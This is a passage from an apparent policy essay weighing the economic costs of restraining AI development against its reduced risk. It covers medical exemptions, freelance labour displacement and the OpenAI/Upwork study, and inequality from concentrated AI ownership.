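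MIRI's exemptions for medicine would reduce this loss, but they help less where progress comes from general models, such as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic already offers to biomedical researchers. Carlsmith accepts that delay harms people alive today, but still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI considerably.

The gains and losses also fall on different people. The Remote Labor Index values a project at the freelancer's fee, but when AI does the job, the client saves that fee and the freelancer loses it. Society gains only if the freelancer finds something else useful to do. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets, so some freelancers gain while others lose.

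Sytsma warns that if a few companies own most of the AI, inequality could worsen even as total output grows. Those companies and their customers would lose the most from a lower cap, while everyone would benefit from the reduced risk, including people in countries with no AI industry and little say in where the cap is set.
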